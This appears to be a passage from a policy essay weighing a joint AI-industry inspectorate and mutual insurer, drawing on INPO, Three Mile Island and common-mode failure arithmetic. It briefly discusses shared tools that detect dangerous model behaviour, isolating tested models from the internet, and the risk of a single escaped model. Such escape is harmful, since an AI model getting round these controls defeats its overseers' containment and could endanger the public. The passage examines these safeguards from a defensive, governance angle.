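Trout would impose his mandate only on the most advanced developers. They will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous ability, so their inspectors could study it and warn others. That advantage lasts only until outsiders build equally capable models. INPO had a similar limitation, since it could inspect American plants but could do nothing about the Soviet reactor that damaged American utilities' reputation in 1986. A body that covers only some developers can reduce accidents among its members, but an outsider's accident can still damage their reputation.

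Members and their customers could pressure some outsiders. Cloud companies could ask for a safety certificate before they rent out the computers needed to train a frontier model, much as Ford and General Motors demanded environmental certificates from their suppliers. This would work better on an American startup than on a developer with its own computers or a foreign government's support.

International membership raises a question of fairness. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A Chinese developer could suspect the same of an inspectorate run by its American rivals. WANO, with its worldwide membership, would be a better model than INPO here, though it relies on national regulators for enforcement.

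### No agreed measure of safety

INPO inspects a few types of reactor that change slowly, and experienced operators largely agree on what a well-run plant looks like. AI models change within months, and there is no agreed test for whether a very capable model is safe.

A joint body could still inspect the parts of the job that people understand. Inspectors could check whether a test environment was isolated and whether managers acted on warnings, without knowing how to measure a model's intentions. They would have to visit more often than every two years. Desai describes a new service, from AIUC and an accountants' association, that retests AI agents every quarter, which is closer to the pace needed. However, good procedures would not prove that a model was safe, and a certificate that implied that they did could do harm.

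### Rescue, and a first disaster too large to learn from

Trout expects that as AI developers become more important to the economy and national security, the government will become more willing to help them after a disaster. It could offer a bailout, emergency services, aid to victims, cheap loans or government contracts. Developers that count on this help have less reason to be careful. Trout also fears a backlash, but a government that punishes the industry after a disaster is less likely to rescue it. Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the first losses themselves. But $2 billion of coverage is less than 2 percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so after a disaster that large, developers could still hope for government help with the rest.

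Three Mile Island was mild enough that the nuclear industry had decades to apply its lessons. The first major AI disaster could be a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. An inspectorate founded afterwards would come too late for the victims, and the threat of liability is a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds the whole industry's wealth.

Trout replies that AI developers need not wait for a disaster as nuclear operators did. The history of the 1975 amendment gives little reason to be confident of this, but the incidents of 2026 gave AI developers useful warnings that were serious enough to change minds while still being small enough to study. Trout also wants the insurer to search systematically for new threats. He finds that insurers price recognised risks fairly well but fail badly with those they never considered, such as the terrorist attacks of 2001.

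### Faults that developers share

Common-mode faults are the best practical argument for a joint body, because a developer that looks only at its own systems can easily miss them. Suppose five developers have the same hidden weakness, and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing a near miss in any year. If they keep near misses to themselves, four of the five will learn nothing in a typical year. If they share them, there is a 67 percent chance that all five will hear of one within a year. Hatz cites Ortega's recommendation that developers decide in advance which events they must report, which would leave less room for excuses afterwards.

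A joint body would also need some independence from its members' wish to protect the industry's reputation. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout recounts that other nuclear operators then pressed the two companies to settle to avoid further publicity. INPO was already circulating lessons privately. Companies that share a reputation may therefore tell one another about a fault but keep it from the public.

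Shared testing could reveal how often different companies' models fail together. A developer can test its rivals' public models, but not their unreleased ones. An inspectorate with access to all of them could give every model the same tasks and attacks, and tell a hospital, for example, whether one company's model was a sensible backup for another's. It could also keep a confidential register of the data, software and contractors each developer used.

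An individual developer has little reason to choose a different component just to make the industry more varied, but a mutual insurer has reason to encourage variety. Suppose an insurer has five members, each with $2 billion of cover and a component that has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year. The insurer's average yearly loss is $500 million whether the members share the same component or use different ones that fail independently. But the chance that all five claim in the same year, for a total of $10 billion, is 5 percent if they share a component and about 3 in 10 million if their components fail independently. The insurer could therefore reasonably charge more for a component that most members already use.

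The example also shows a weakness in Trout's plan. In a mutual, members without losses pay for those that have them, but a common-mode failure would cause losses for every member. The insurer would then need money from outside the industry, perhaps from other insurers or the government, and a government guarantee could revive the hope of rescue.

Common standards could make developers fail in the same way. Friedman expects joint liability to encourage developers to share tools that detect dangerous behaviour in AI. Suppose five developers each use their own tool, and each tool has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least one tool will fail is 23 percent, but the chance that all five will is negligible. If the developers all adopt a better tool with a 2 percent chance of failure, the chance of any failure drops to 2 percent, but a failure would affect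 all five.

The shared tool is safer if a single escaped model could cause a catastrophe, or if one accident would discredit the industry. But separate tools are safer if the main danger is that hospitals and banks will lose every AI system on the same day.

A joint body can get some of both benefits by specifying the required result and letting developers choose the method. For example, it could require that no model under test be able to reach the internet, without telling developers which software to use. INPO's objectives work similarly. Inspectors would also need to vary their tests and recruit some people from outside the industry, to avoid the kind of blind spot that nuclear reviewers had before Fukushima.
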